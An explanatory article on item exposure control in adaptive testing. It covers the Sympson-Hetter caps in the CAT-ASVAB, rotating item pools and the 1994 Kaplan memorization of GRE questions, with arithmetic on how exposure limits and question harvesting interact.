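# Item exposure control and item-bank security in high-stakes testing, and what they imply for reusing secret AI safety probes

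## How secret test questions are reused and how they leak

A high-stakes test is an exam whose result decides something important for the candidate, such as a university place, a nursing licence or a military promotion. The agencies that run these tests keep most of their questions secret and reuse many of them. Item exposure control is the part of educational measurement that deals with how often a secret question can appear before too many future candidates know it. Item-bank security is the wider task of keeping the stock of questions from leaking. People who evaluate AI models with limited stocks of secret prompts now face a similar problem, which testing agencies have worked on for much longer.

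In testing, an *item* is one question with its scoring key. An agency's *item bank* is all the items it holds, whether or not they are in use, and the *item pool* is the part of the bank it uses to build tests during a given period. A *test form* is a fixed set of items that many candidates receive together.

Two rates measure how heavily an agency reuses its item pool. The *exposure rate* of an item is the share of test sessions in which it appears. *Test overlap* is the average share of items that two candidates' tests have in common. *Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate* (Chen, Ankenmann and Spray, 1999) gives an example with ten items and four tests of five items each. One item appears in all four tests (exposure rate 1), two appear in one test each (0.25), and one never appears. The four tests form six pairs, which share 16 items out of a possible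 30, so the overlap is 53%.

*Preknowledge* is a candidate's knowledge of live items before the test, and *harvesting* is the organized collection of live items by memorizing, recording or copying them. A *compromised* item is one that has reached future candidates, or that the testing agency presumes has reached them. LSAC's *Test Security*, a research page from the council that runs the US law school admission test, calls an item compromised as soon as a test taker has prior knowledge of it. *Defining Item Compromise* (Zara, 2006) also requires that the item's statistics have shifted, usually making it look easier, and that the agency has reason to attribute the shift to circulation or overuse. Zara, who worked for the test-centre company Pearson VUE, objected that researchers treat exposure as a proxy for compromise. An item can be compromised after being shown once to the wrong candidate,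 or stay secure after being shown to hundreds of thousands of people, so exposure rates measure the opportunity for theft and other evidence is needed to establish that theft occurred.

### Why agencies do not simply write new questions

One reason to reuse questions is to keep scores comparable. Two forms of the same test are never equally hard, so a score of 70 on the March form and a score of 70 on the June form may reflect different levels of ability. *Equating* is the statistical adjustment that makes the scores comparable, and it needs some link between the forms. Kolen (1988) gives an example in *Traditional Equating Methodology*. Group A averages 72 on one 100-item form, and Group B averages 77 on another. Those averages alone don't show whether the second form is easier or Group B is stronger. But the forms share 20 items, on which Group A got 65% right and Group B 75%. Group B therefore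 looks 10 percentage points stronger, yet it scored only 5 points higher overall, which suggests that its form was about 5 points harder. Kolen warns that this is a considerable oversimplification and that a real equating method might even find the second form easier. Still, without the 20 reused items, there would be no basis for comparing the forms' difficulty in this example.

The SAT, the US college admission test, first equated its forms through such anchor items in 1941, according to *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025). An agency can do without anchors by handing out two whole forms alternately in the same room, so that chance makes the two groups equal. This still requires reuse, because one form must be old to connect the new scores to the old scale. Kolen also advises using long anchor sets that are small versions of the whole test, which is statistically sound but shows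 new candidates more old material.

Suppose the anchor leaked, the two groups were equally able, and Group B's lead on the 20 shared items came entirely from preknowledge. The agency would conclude that Group B was strong and its form was hard, when the form was actually slightly easy. It would then raise the scores of everyone who took that form, including honest candidates.

The second reason for reuse is labour. Somebody has to write each new item, others have to review it, and the agency has to try it out on real candidates before it can count towards a score. Moses describes the usual arrangement, in which the agency includes new items unscored in a live test, estimates their statistics from the answers, and only then adds them to the pool. Some candidates have therefore already seen an item before its first scored use. According to Wang (2016), on-demand programs such as the GRE (the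 US graduate admission test) and TOEFL (an English test for foreign applicants) use some items repeatedly to save this development cost.

### Three ways of giving a test

The simplest way to deliver a test is to give every candidate the same form on the same day, so every item has an exposure rate of 1. If the agency discards the form afterwards, this exposure matters little, because what candidates remember won't help the next cohort. Almost all the risk comes before the exam, when printers, carriers and proctors handle the paper forms and any single copy contains the whole test. According to FSBPT, the US federation of physical therapy licensing boards, if a booklet disappears before the exam, the agency may have to void results, possibly including those of innocent candidates. The agency can still score the exam if a booklet disappears afterwards, but it may have to retire the items permanently.

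An agency with an item bank can assemble several forms and use them on different dates or at the same time. If Kolen's two 100-item forms, which share 20 anchor items, each go to half of the candidates, the anchors have an exposure rate of 1, the other 160 items have a rate of 0.5, and the average overlap between two candidates is 60%. Stocking (1993) points out in *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm* that paper programs like this control exposure mostly through policy, by deciding how often a form may be reused and how often a candidate may retake the test. With computers, an agency can vary forms further through linear on-the-fly testing, in which software draws a different form from the pool for each candidate.

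The third delivery method is the *computerized adaptive test* (CAT), which chooses each item from a pool based on the candidate's answers so far. The GMAT for business schools, the US nursing licence exam and the US military's entrance battery have all used it. Adaptive tests are shorter for the same precision, and agencies can offer them on most days of the year because candidates don't all need the same items at the same time. This makes stolen items more useful, because an item memorized on Monday may still be in use on Tuesday, or on any later day until the pool is withdrawn.

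*Summary of Literature Review of Item Exposure, Test Security, and Forensics* (Waugh, Walion and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US Air Force, cites research that rates adaptive and on-the-fly tests as more resistant to cheating than paper tests. That seems right for copying from a neighbour, and when the same paper forms are reused every year. But a question pool that stays open all year is more vulnerable to people who collect questions after the test than a paper form that the agency uses once and discards.

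### Why an adaptive test keeps choosing the same few items

Adaptive tests run on *item response theory* (IRT), a family of statistical models that give the chance of a right answer from a candidate's ability and an item's properties. In a common version, a candidate of ability $\theta$ answers an item correctly with probability

$$P(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $b$ is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of success is one half, and $a$ is its discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. (Simpler models give every item the same $a$; a more elaborate one adds a floor for lucky guesses.) The agency estimates $a$ and $b$ from tryout data and then holds them fixed. How much an answer tells the agency about a candidate of ability $\theta$ is the item's *information*:

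$$I(\theta)=a^2\,P(\theta)\,\bigl(1-P(\theta)\bigr)$$

The variance of a candidate's ability estimate is roughly one divided by the total information of the items the candidate has answered. The obvious way to build a short, precise test is therefore to pick, at each step, the unused item with the most information at the current estimate.

The problem arises because the information formula squares $a$. For a candidate at $\theta=0$, an item with $b=0$ and $a=2$ provides information of 1, four times the 0.25 from an item with the same difficulty and $a=1$. The software therefore always chooses the sharper item, and uses the ordinary one only when the sharp ones have run out. For a candidate at $\theta=2$, the same sharp item is far too easy and provides only 0.07, less than the ordinary item's 0.10, but the software then chooses another sharp item with a difficulty near 2. As a result, a small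 group of items supplies nearly all the questions at each ability level.

Reuse is worse at the start of the test, when the software has no information about the candidate. In the plain version, everyone begins from the same estimate and so gets the same first item. The first answer, right or wrong, leads to one of two second items, and the next answer leads to one of four third items. Across all candidates, the first three items therefore come from a set of at most seven, however large the pool.

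Simulations confirm this. Chen and colleagues report 7,000 simulated tests of 20 items each, selected from a pool of 360 real mathematics items by maximum information with no exposure control. At least one item appeared in every test, and 61% of the pool never appeared. The simulated candidates were spread evenly from very weak to very strong. Real candidates cluster in the middle, which would probably concentrate item use further. Su, Choe and Chang (2025), in *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing*, found the same pattern in personality questionnaires. With a 120-item instrument and tests of 20 items, greedy selection used only about 25 different items over 100 simulated sessions at a given trait level.

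Restricting the software's choice of items has a drawback. *Overexposure and underexposure of items in computerized adaptive testing* (2001), a paper from the Dutch testing institute Cito, states that exposure control affects the efficiency of the test. But Su and colleagues used randomized selection to bring nearly every item into use with only a small loss of accuracy. They showed this on questionnaires, where people don't buy the answers.

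### The arithmetic of a limited pool

One identity organizes the whole subject. Let a pool hold $n$ items, let every test have $L$ items, and let $r_i$ be the exposure rate of item $i$. Each session uses up exactly $L$ places, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i = L \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \bar r=\frac{L}{n}$$

A pool of 400 items and a test of 40 give a mean exposure rate of 0.10. Changing how items are selected, writing better items, or testing fewer candidates can't lower that mean. The *exposure cap*, the highest rate that an agency allows for any item, can't be lower than the mean. With a cap of 0.08, the 400 items could fill an average of only 32 places per session, but the test needs 40. An agency that wants a cap below 0.10 must enlarge the pool or shorten the test.

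The rules of thumb that Waugh and colleagues collect express this identity in terms of pool size. For a form that candidates take on one day a year, they cite a minimum pool of twice the test length, which gives a mean exposure rate of 0.5. For adaptive tests, they cite 8 to 10 times the test length, which gives 0.125 to 0.10.

The mean is only half of the story, since an agency can reach a mean of 0.10 by using every item equally or by working a quarter of the pool to death. Chen and colleagues derive what the unevenness costs. With many sessions, and $S_r^2$ for the variance of the exposure rates across the pool, the average test overlap is

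$$\bar T=\bar r+\frac{S_r^2}{\bar r}$$

If all items are used equally often, the variance is zero and the overlap equals the mean rate, so two candidates in the 400-item example share 4 of their 40 items on average. Uneven use increases the overlap. In the uncontrolled simulation, the mean rate was 5.6% and the overlap was 30%. The simulated pool of 360 items therefore had the same overlap as an evenly used pool of about 66 items (20 items per test divided by 0.30).

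Adding items to the pool reduces overlap surprisingly little when the selection rule still favours some items over others. Chen and colleagues cite another simulation, with 30-item tests and again no exposure control, in which doubling the pool from 360 to 720 items cut the overlap only from 37% to 34%. By the same division, the 360 additional items raised the effective pool from about 81 to about 88.

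### How items get out

Overlap also measures how much can leak in the most common way, when candidates talk to each other. If someone remembers a whole test perfectly and tells a friend, the overlap is the share of the friend's test that the friend will recognize on average. An overlap of 10% gives the friend a small advantage.

Harvesters can expose most of an item pool because they combine what they collect over many sittings. Waugh and colleagues describe sellers who hire people to sit a test and memorize items or secretly photograph them. In the 400-item pool with even, random use, each sitting reveals a tenth of the pool, and $s$ sittings together reveal a share of $1-0.9^s$. Twenty-two sittings are enough to reveal 90% if every item shown is captured. A crew relying on memory would need more sittings than one using hidden cameras, because recall is far from perfect. Uneven use again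 helps the harvesters, since the items they collect first are the ones their next customer is most likely to see.

Candidates can also learn secret items by taking the test more than once. In the Air Force promotion system that Waugh and colleagues were asked about, an airman might take the same knowledge test four to seven times over the years of eligibility. Zara mentions a national program that was gathering evidence of candidates who used their first attempt to study the test and tried seriously only on the second. Computer-based programs can withhold every item a returning candidate has already seen, provided the program can identify the candidate.

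Exposure control gives some protection against all of these routes, because the items leak through test sessions and each session shows only $L$ items, which the agency chooses. When exposure rates are lower and more even, items leaked from one session are less useful to the next candidate. Taking a pool out of use limits how long its leaked items remain useful.

Questions can also leak outside the testing session. Item writers, reviewers and testing staff see them before any candidate does, and Waugh and colleagues describe deliberate and careless leaks from all three groups, along with stray e-mails and files that reach the wrong people. Intruders can also steal complete test files, answers included, from administration servers. *Test Fraud Threats* (Foster, 2021) lists this alongside the theft of booklets in shipping or storage, and calls it routine in some sectors, though Foster runs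 a company that sells test security, so "routine" deserves some caution. Whoever holds the file has all 400 items, including any with an exposure rate of zero, and a customer who studies them will recognize the whole test however evenly the items were exposed. Splitting the bank into separate pools, as Waugh and colleagues note, reduces what a single break-in can reveal.

Finally, the testing agency itself may publish the questions, because some US states have required certain tests to disclose their items after the exam. Kolen describes the standard solution, which is to put the anchor items in a separate section that doesn't count towards the score. The agency can then publish every scored question and still use the anchor items to link the exam to the next form. If it reuses the published questions in a live test, candidates may already have seen them, and an exposure cap only limits how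 many candidates benefit.

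## The US military's adaptive test: capping how often a question appears

The Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB) is a set of short tests on subjects such as arithmetic, vocabulary, electronics and car repair. It determines who may enlist in the US military and which jobs a recruit can train for. The military introduced an adaptive version, the CAT-ASVAB, at selected sites in 1990 and at all its entrance processing stations in 1996 and 1997. Two government researchers, J. B. Sympson and R. D. Hetter, had worked out in 1985 how to cap the exposure rate of every item in such a test. Methods based on theirs became the industry's de facto standard, according to *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests* (van der Linden and Veldkamp, 2002).

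Hetter and Sympson explain the method in a chapter of the Defense Manpower Data Center's *CAT-ASVAB Technical Bulletin #1* (2006). They write that a paper program produces several parallel forms and discards them after some years. An adaptive test needs a much larger stock of items, which would be prohibitively expensive to discard on the same schedule. But the computer that delivers the adaptive test can also control how often each item appears.

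### Random choice among the best few

The early CAT-ASVAB research, run on Apple III microcomputers, used a rule called 5-4-3-2-1. The software picked the first item at random from the five most informative, the second from the top four still unused, the third from the top three and the fourth from the top two. From the fifth item on, it picked the most informative item available.

This makes the order of the items hard to predict, but it does little to reduce how often they are used. If the ranking of the items stayed the same during the first five picks, the second pick would come from the four items left over from the first, the third from the remaining three, and so on, so every candidate would see the same five items in some order. In a real test the ranking shifts as the ability estimate changes, so candidates' tests do differ, but Hetter and Sympson still report substantial overexposure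 of the most informative items.

Kelly (1999), in *A Review of Item Exposure Control Procedures for Enhancing Test Security*, describes a variant that randomizes every pick. The software ranks the four best items and chooses among them with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. An item that stays at the top of the ranking has a 40% chance of being picked at each step, so the probability that it has appeared after three steps is $1-0.6^3$, or 78%. With either rule, the agency cannot choose an exposure rate in advance.

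### The Sympson-Hetter method

Sympson and Hetter separated selecting an item from showing it. Each item $i$ gets an exposure parameter $K_i$ between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the software shows the item once it has selected it. If $P(S_i)$ is the share of tests in which the software selects the item, its exposure rate is

$$P(A_i)=K_i\,P(S_i)$$

To keep that rate at or below a cap $r$, the agency sets

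$$K_i=\begin{cases} r/P(S_i) & \text{if } P(S_i)>r\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the software selects an item in 50% of tests and the cap is 0.20, the item's parameter is 0.20/0.50 = 0.40, and it now appears in 20% of tests. In the other 30%, the software skips it and uses the next-best item. If the software used to select that second item in 15% of tests, it may now select it in as many as 45%. At that rate, the second item needs a parameter of 0.20/0.45 = 0.44, and the software will skip it in some tests and use a third. Each correction changes the selection rates of other items, so the agency has to find the parameters by repeated simulation.

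For the CAT-ASVAB, the procedure ran as follows:

1. Choose the cap $r$.
2. For each of 37 ability levels, rank all the items in the pool by how much information they give at that level.
3. Give every item a parameter of 1.
4. Simulate a test for each of 1,900 candidates, with abilities drawn from a normal distribution. Whenever the software selects an item, draw a random number between 0 and 1. Show the item if the number is no larger than $K_i$. Otherwise set the item aside for that candidate and try the next most informative one.
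5. Count how often the software selected each item and how often it showed it.
6. Compute new parameters from the selection rates.
7. Check that at least as many items as the test has places have a parameter of 1, and if not, raise the largest parameters to 1. This prevents a candidate from running out of items before the test is complete.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 until the highest exposure rate in the pool settles slightly above $r$.

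A tiny pool makes the repetition easier to follow. Let a test consist of a single item, let the pool hold four items that rank in the same order for everyone, and let the cap be 0.25. These are the exposure rates in each round:

| Round | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

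The parameters end up at 0.25, 0.33, 0.50 and 1. If the pool had ten items instead of four, the results for the first four would be the same and items 5 to 10 would stay at 0%. The method makes no further adjustments once no item exceeds the cap, even if much of the pool is still unused.

In live testing the parameters stay fixed, and each candidate starts with the whole pool available. Suppose the best item for a candidate has a parameter of 0.40 and the software draws the random number 0.73. It sets that item aside for the rest of the test and draws a new number for the next-best item.

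### What the cap achieved and what it cost

The military based its caps on the exposure rates of the paper ASVAB, which had six forms. Four of the tests in the battery make up the score that determines whether someone may enlist. Each paper form had its own items for those four tests, so a given item reached about one candidate in six. Each version of the other tests appeared in two forms, so its items reached about one candidate in three. The adaptive battery started with two item pools, which the military also calls "forms", although the software assembles a new test from them for each candidate. To get the same overall rates from two pools, Hetter and Sympson set the cap within each pool at 1/3 for the enlistment tests and 2/3 for the others. They did not derive these caps from an estimate of how much theft the test could withstand.

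They report the highest exposure rate of any item for two of the enlistment tests, both with a cap of 1/3:

| Simulation round | Arithmetic Reasoning | Paragraph Comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 100% |
| Second | 56.2% | 54.0% |
| Third | 39.7% | 41.2% |
| Fourth | 36.7% | 36.1% |
| Sixth | 35.4% | 35.2% |
| Tenth | 36.5% | 35.7% |

Most of the improvement comes in the first three corrections, after which the maximum stays between about 35% and 37%. Some of that overshoot is probably sampling noise. With 1,900 simulated candidates, the observed rate for an item with a true rate of 1/3 has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so if several dozen items were at the cap, the highest observed rate would usually be near 35.5%. The cap is approximate in newer systems too. *S2A3* (2026), on a randomized method for the Duolingo English Test, reports maximum rates of 1.09%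 to 1.24% against a target of 1%.

The cap makes the test less precise, because the software can no longer always show the most informative item. Hetter and Sympson compared simulated tests with and without the cap, using 500 simulated candidates at each of 31 ability levels. In Arithmetic Reasoning the loss of precision was very small at every level. In Paragraph Comprehension it was more noticeable, but only for candidates of average ability. They don't explain the difference, but pool size is a likely reason. With a cap of 1/3, the 10-item Paragraph Comprehension test needs at least 30 items in regular use, and its pools had only about 50 that ever came up in simulation. The 15-item Arithmetic Reasoning test needed 45 and had 94.

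An adaptive test can lose some precision and still be more reliable than a longer paper test. The Defense Manpower Data Center also estimated reliability, the correlation between two simulated tests of the same candidate, with the caps in force, and the adaptive tests were more reliable in every comparison. For Mathematics Knowledge, reliability was about 0.93 for the 15-item adaptive test and 0.85 for the 25-item paper version. For Paragraph Comprehension, it was about 0.85 for the 10-item adaptive test and 0.76 for the 15-item paper version.

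Part of that margin came from writing more items. The original pools for Arithmetic Reasoning and Word Knowledge gave less information than the paper test for candidates in the middle of the range, so the agency had to add items to both. The item writers had aimed for an even spread of difficulty from very easy to very hard, which left too few items of medium difficulty, where most candidates are and where the cap restricts the best items most. The pools also contained very easy and very hard items that the software never used. The bulletin advises future developers to write most items at medium difficulty.

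All these figures come from simulations in which the item statistics are exactly right and the simulated candidates behave as the model predicts. Hetter and Sympson called for checking the results against item use in live tests. If real applicants were stronger on average than the simulated ones, for example, the harder items would appear more often than their parameters allow for.

### Hard items that nearly every strong candidate sees

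Hetter and Sympson found no loss of precision for very weak and very strong candidates, and even some gains. This probably means that the cap barely restricted the items those candidates saw, because it applies to the average over all candidates. If only the strongest fifth of candidates get a certain hard item, and all of them get it, its overall exposure rate is 0.20. Under a cap of 0.20, its parameter is 1, so the software never holds it back.

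Kelly describes a simulation by Stocking and Lewis in which this happened. One very difficult item appeared in 20% of all simulated tests, but in nearly 100% of the tests of highly able candidates. This is a serious weakness in a test that people pay to cheat on. A customer who has memorized leaked items answers them correctly, which raises the ability estimate. The software then moves on to the hard items, which the overall cap protects least.

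Stocking and Lewis's remedy was to apply the cap separately at each ability level. Each item has a separate exposure parameter for each level, and the software uses the one that matches the candidate's current ability estimate. A hard item that strong candidates would otherwise always see has a low parameter for them and a parameter of 1 for everyone else. Kelly reports that ETS, the company behind the GRE, was using this method for the test's adaptive version in 1999. At about the same time, Davey and Parshall proposed making an item's parameter depend instead on which items have already appeared in the test, which should break up groups of items that tend to appear together.

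Capping exposure separately at each ability level takes more items than a single overall cap, because the minimum number of items then applies at each level. With 20-item tests and a cap of 0.20, at least 100 items must be in use at each level, although neighbouring levels can share many of them. Good items that are very hard are often scarce, and without enough of them the software has to give strong candidates questions that are too easy to measure them well.

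### Bringing neglected items into use

The Sympson-Hetter method limits how often popular items appear but does little to increase the use of unpopular ones, as the ten-item version of the small example showed. The *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2024) makes the same criticism. Van der Linden and Veldkamp write that most items in real adaptive programs are hardly exposed. An agency has paid to write and try out those items, and every test slot they don't fill goes to an item that more people have already seen.

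The other popular strategy, according to the survey, is a-stratified selection, which Chang and Ying proposed in 1999. The agency sorts the pool by $a$, the discrimination parameter, and divides it into layers. The test starts in the layer with the least discriminating items and moves up to the most discriminating. Within a layer, the software chooses an item whose difficulty is close to the current ability estimate.

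The software saves its sharpest items for later in the test because a sharp item is informative only when its difficulty is close to the candidate's ability, and at the start the software has no good estimate of that ability. It uses the ordinary items while the estimate improves. With 360 items in four layers of 90, and five items from each layer in a 20-item test, every layer has a mean exposure rate of 5.6%.

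Stratification, however, doesn't cap how often an item appears. If item difficulties are unevenly spread within a layer, one item may be the closest match for a large share of candidates. In *Maximum information stratification method for controlling item exposure in computerized adaptive testing*, Barrada, Mazuela and Olea therefore classify stratification as a remedy for underexposure and Sympson-Hetter as a remedy for overexposure.

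Stratification can also reduce precision. *A Modified a-Stratified Method for Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Gu, Ling and Qu, 2019) cites research showing that stratification can use too few of the sharpest items late in the test. The modified method recovers some precision by taking more items from the sharper layers. In the example above, taking 2, 4, 6 and 8 items from the four layers, from bluntest to sharpest, would raise the sharpest layer's mean exposure rate from 5.6% to 8.9% and lower the bluntest layer's to 2.2%, so the sharpest items would again be seen most often.

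### Adjusting exposure during live testing

Sympson-Hetter requires the agency to run simulations before the test goes live. Van der Linden and Veldkamp call this tedious and time-consuming, particularly when each ability level has its own caps. Selection rates also depend on which items are in the pool, so removing a few leaked items can make the existing parameters wrong for the rest.

Their alternative makes the random draws before the test begins. For each candidate, the software decides item by item whether the item is eligible, and leaves the ineligible ones out of that candidate's pool. It calculates the probability of eligibility from running counts. In the ordinary case, where enough eligible items remain to build a valid test, the formula reduces to

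$$P(E_i)=\min\left(1,\; r\,\frac{\rho_i}{\alpha_i}\right)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the number of past candidates for whom item $i$ was eligible, and $\alpha_i$ is the number who got it. Suppose the cap is 0.20, and an item was eligible for all of the first 1,000 candidates and appeared in 400 tests. The probability that it is eligible for the next candidate is 0.20 × 1,000/400 = 0.50. The software shows the item in about 40% of the tests for which it is eligible, so its exposure rate from then on is about 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. If the software starts to select the item less often, the counts change and the probability rises again, with no new simulation.

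Real tests also have content rules, such as a minimum number of algebra questions. Van der Linden and Veldkamp handle these with *shadow tests*. Before choosing each question, the software assembles a complete test that obeys all the rules and includes the items the candidate has already answered, then takes the best unused item from it. If the ineligible items make a valid test impossible, the software allows those items for that candidate, and the running counts correct for the extra exposures later. In a study funded by the LSAT's owner and using an LSAT item pool, they report perfect control of exposure rates and a negligible effect on the accuracy of scores.

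The method starts with no counts, so the first candidates get the favoured items without restriction, and the probabilities can fluctuate until enough people have taken the test. *Improving Item-Exposure Control in Adaptive Testing* (van der Linden and Choi, 2020) changed the starting procedure and made the feedback faster. It also dealt with the fact that the software can only estimate a candidate's ability, which makes it harder to cap exposure by ability level. An earlier paper, *Conditional item-exposure control in adaptive testing using item-ineligibility probabilities*, had extended the live method to such caps and tried it on an adaptive version of the LSAT.

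### A cap doesn't limit how many people have seen an item

All these caps limit a rate. The number of people who have seen an item is that rate multiplied by the number of sessions, and it keeps growing for as long as the item stays in use. For an item with an exposure rate of exactly 0.20:

| Candidates tested | Expected number who have seen the item |
|---|---|
| 100 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 |
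| 100,000 | 20,000 |

On average, the fifth candidate is the first to see an item at the 0.20 cap. If a single dishonest candidate is enough to compromise an item, as Zara argued, the cap delays the compromise but can't prevent it. A cap of 0.05 would reduce the number of people who see the item from 20,000 to 5,000, but a 40-item test would then need a pool of at least 800 items instead of 200. Better selection rules can't lower the mean exposure rate. With 100,000 candidates, 40-item tests and a pool of 400, an average of 10,000 people see each item under any selection rule.

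A cap limits how useful a leaked item is to the next candidate. With a cap of 0.20, someone who has memorized one item has at most a 20% chance of being given it, unless the item appears much more often for candidates at that person's ability level. The average share of items that two tests have in common can't exceed the cap either, but this does little to stop a seller who combines items from many sittings.

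The Defense Manpower Data Center's *ASVAB Technical Bulletin No. 3* (2008) warns that even with caps, repeated exposure of the adaptive pools can lead to compromise, though the adaptive test is much more secure than the paper one. On 25 August 2008, the agency replaced the three pools in regular use with four new ones. Two of the retired pools dated from the first live use of the CAT-ASVAB in 1990.

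The new arrangement relied less on the cap and more on the number of pools. For every test in the battery, the agency set the cap within a pool at 2/3 and divided candidates among four pools, so the maximum exposure rate across all candidates was 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6. For the enlistment tests, the cap within a pool had been 1/3, so it doubled while the overall maximum stayed the same. The exposure parameters in the new pools ranged from 0.67 to 1, so the software skipped even the most popular items no more than a third of the time.

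The agency built five pools from its new items, reserving one for use over the internet, and says that fewer pools would have given more precise scores. Average reliability fell by 0.01 to 0.03 in eight of the battery's ten tests, but it stayed at or above that of the paper version in every test. The agency accepted the lower precision partly to reduce the threat of compromise.

Many people see an item even when its overall exposure rate is 1/6. Between 17 September 2007 and 31 January 2008, 103,438 first-time applicants took the adaptive battery as part of a study to equate the new pools with the old. An item with that rate would have reached about 17,000 of them.

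The agency can't replace the items quickly. It wrote about 1,000 new ones for each of the ten tests and tried them out in live sessions, where each candidate answered one unscored new item per test. Every new item needed at least 1,200 answers, so the tryout took at least 1.2 million sessions, or more than four years of testing at the pace of the equating study. Between 473 and 665 items per test passed all the reviews. If the agency repeated the tryout with its new pools in use, about 200,000 people would have seen an item with an overall exposure rate of 1/6 by the time the replacements were ready.

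## The computerized GRE: memorized questions and rotating pools

An exposure cap limits how much one stolen question helps the next candidate, but a group can collect many questions by combining what its members remember. In 1994 Kaplan, a US test-preparation company, demonstrated this by sending employees to take the new adaptive GRE and memorize questions. It then gave the resulting list to ETS (the Educational Testing Service), which runs the GRE. ETS restricted the test, began to rotate its question pools and sued Kaplan. The fullest account is by the federal judge in that lawsuit, Motz (1997), in *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd*.

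### How Kaplan rebuilt the test from memory

ETS introduced the adaptive GRE in November 1993 and planned to phase out the paper version by 1997. It gave the paper test four times a year with new questions each time, but offered the adaptive test almost every day and reused its questions. About 100,000 of the 420,000 people who took the GRE in 1994 took it on a computer, according to Deseret News' *Testing by computer suspended after cheating potential found* (1994).

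ETS used only one pool of questions at a time. The first pool was in use from November 1993 to the end of September 1994, and a second replaced it in October. Yet when a New York State Senate committee asked about security in May 1994, ETS answered that the program used many pools at once.

Some ETS staff saw the danger a year before the launch. FairTest, an advocacy group critical of standardized testing, quotes court documents in *ETS and Test Cheating* in which two ETS test developers worried that candidates would pass questions to friends or coaching schools. They also feared that a group might memorize different parts of the pool and combine what they remembered. Another test designer wrote that no amount of exposure control could rule this out.

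Kaplan's employees took the test over about four months:

| Period in 1994 | Employees | Pool in use |
|---|---|---|
| August and soon after | 4 | First |
| 28 October to 15 November | 3 | Second |
| Late November and early December | 15 | Second |

Jose Ferreira, who ran Kaplan's GRE courses, was one of the first four. The other three testified that they went to get a feel for the test, and Ferreira said he was not yet investigating its security. The three visits in the autumn produced lists that shared many questions. Kaplan's president, Jonathan Grayer, then told Ferreira to send people to take the test in other parts of the country to find out whether the repetition was local. Ferreira compiled about 200 live questions from their reports.

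Kaplan sent the list to Nancy Cole, the president of ETS, on 10 December. Ferreira had formatted the questions to look as if they came from ETS's database. Over the next few days Cole allegedly told Grayer that his questions were old. Kaplan then reportedly sent two more employees to take the test, and they confirmed that ETS was still using the same questions.

News reports from that December counted about 20 test-takers, and the court counted 22. Only 18 of the 22 saw the second pool, so the list of live questions came from at most 18 sittings.

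The share of the test that those 200 questions represented is less certain. *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) reports that Kaplan claimed to have 70% to 80% of the questions on the computerized test, and *Testing service cancels February GRE* (Lee, 1995) gives 75%. Neither report states the size of the pool. If the percentages refer to the whole pool, it held between 250 and 290 questions. But Kaplan could only see how often the same questions came up for different employees, which is better evidence about a typical test than about the pool. FairTest also writes that Kaplan had "portions of 200 questions", so some of the questions may have been incomplete.

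### What ETS and Kaplan said about it

ETS suspended the adaptive GRE for the last week of December. It offered the test for three weeks in January 1995, and for two or three weeks a month from February to August. Lee reports that ETS cut the number of test dates by 80%, a larger cut than the judge's account suggests.

In public, ETS played down the risk. Cole called the findings a cause for concern but said there was no evidence any results had been affected. An ETS spokesman, Kevin Gonzalez, later told The Daily Pennsylvanian that there was "no chance" students could have cheated by memorizing questions, because the pools were so large. He said future versions would have more pools and hundreds more questions.

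However, according to FairTest, Cole testified in her deposition that in November 1994 one or two good memorizers could have given a later candidate a substantial advantage. She said her two major concerns were that so few people had collected so many questions and that their tests had overlapped so much.

Kaplan's public statements were unreliable too. Grayer told reporters that Kaplan had heard the same questions over and over from its students, and Ferreira said there was "no organized plan". Motz wrote that such statements appeared untruthful, because Kaplan had sent more than a dozen employees to take the test across the country within a few weeks. *Kaplan Settles Dispute Over Computer Exams*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that Kaplan said when the case ended that it had never had evidence that any student cheated.

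Kaplan also had a business reason to attack the test. Cole argued that computerized tests reduced coaching companies' profits because the companies had to buy computers and offer more classes. Motz thought a jury could conclude that Kaplan had fallen behind in preparing courses for adaptive tests and wanted to discredit the tests to gain time, but he didn't decide whether this was true.

ETS sued Kaplan within weeks for copyright infringement, breach of contract, fraud and unauthorized access to stored communications. In June 1997 Judge Motz let only the copyright claim go to trial. ETS had asked for no damages under the contract and fraud claims, and he noted that Kaplan had arguably done the test at least as much good as harm by getting ETS to improve its security. He also doubted that the confidentiality statement was binding, because candidates first received it on the day of the test,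 too late to get a refund. In his view, Kaplan could legally have just reported the security problem, but it had also run a publicity campaign. The parties settled in January 1998, and Kaplan paid $150,000 and promised not to memorize and reproduce ETS questions again (Viadero, 1998, *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*).

### How much a group of memorizers can recover

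Suppose an item has exposure rate $r$ and each harvester remembers a fraction $m$ of the items in a test. A harvester then comes away with that item with probability $mr$ and misses it with probability $1-mr$. If $h$ harvesters take the test independently, all of them miss it with probability $(1-mr)^h$. The group therefore recovers the item with probability

$$1-(1-mr)^h$$

Suppose a pool has 400 items, each test uses 40, and 20 harvesters each remember half of the items they see. If the software uses all items equally often, each item has an exposure rate of 0.10, and the group recovers it with probability $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The group therefore recovers about 257 items, and a customer who learns them all will recognize about 26 of the 40 questions on the test.

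Now suppose the software selects some items more often than others, so that 100 common items have an exposure rate of 0.30 and the other 300 have a rate of 0.033. Each 40-item test still contains, on average, 30 common items and 10 rare ones. The same 20 harvesters recover 96% of the common items but only 29% of the rare ones, for a total of about 182 items, or 45% of the pool. The customer will recognize about 29 of the 30 common questions and 3 of the 10 rare ones, which makes 79% of the test. The group has collected 75 fewer items than from the evenly used pool, but its list is worth more because it covers more of the customer's test.

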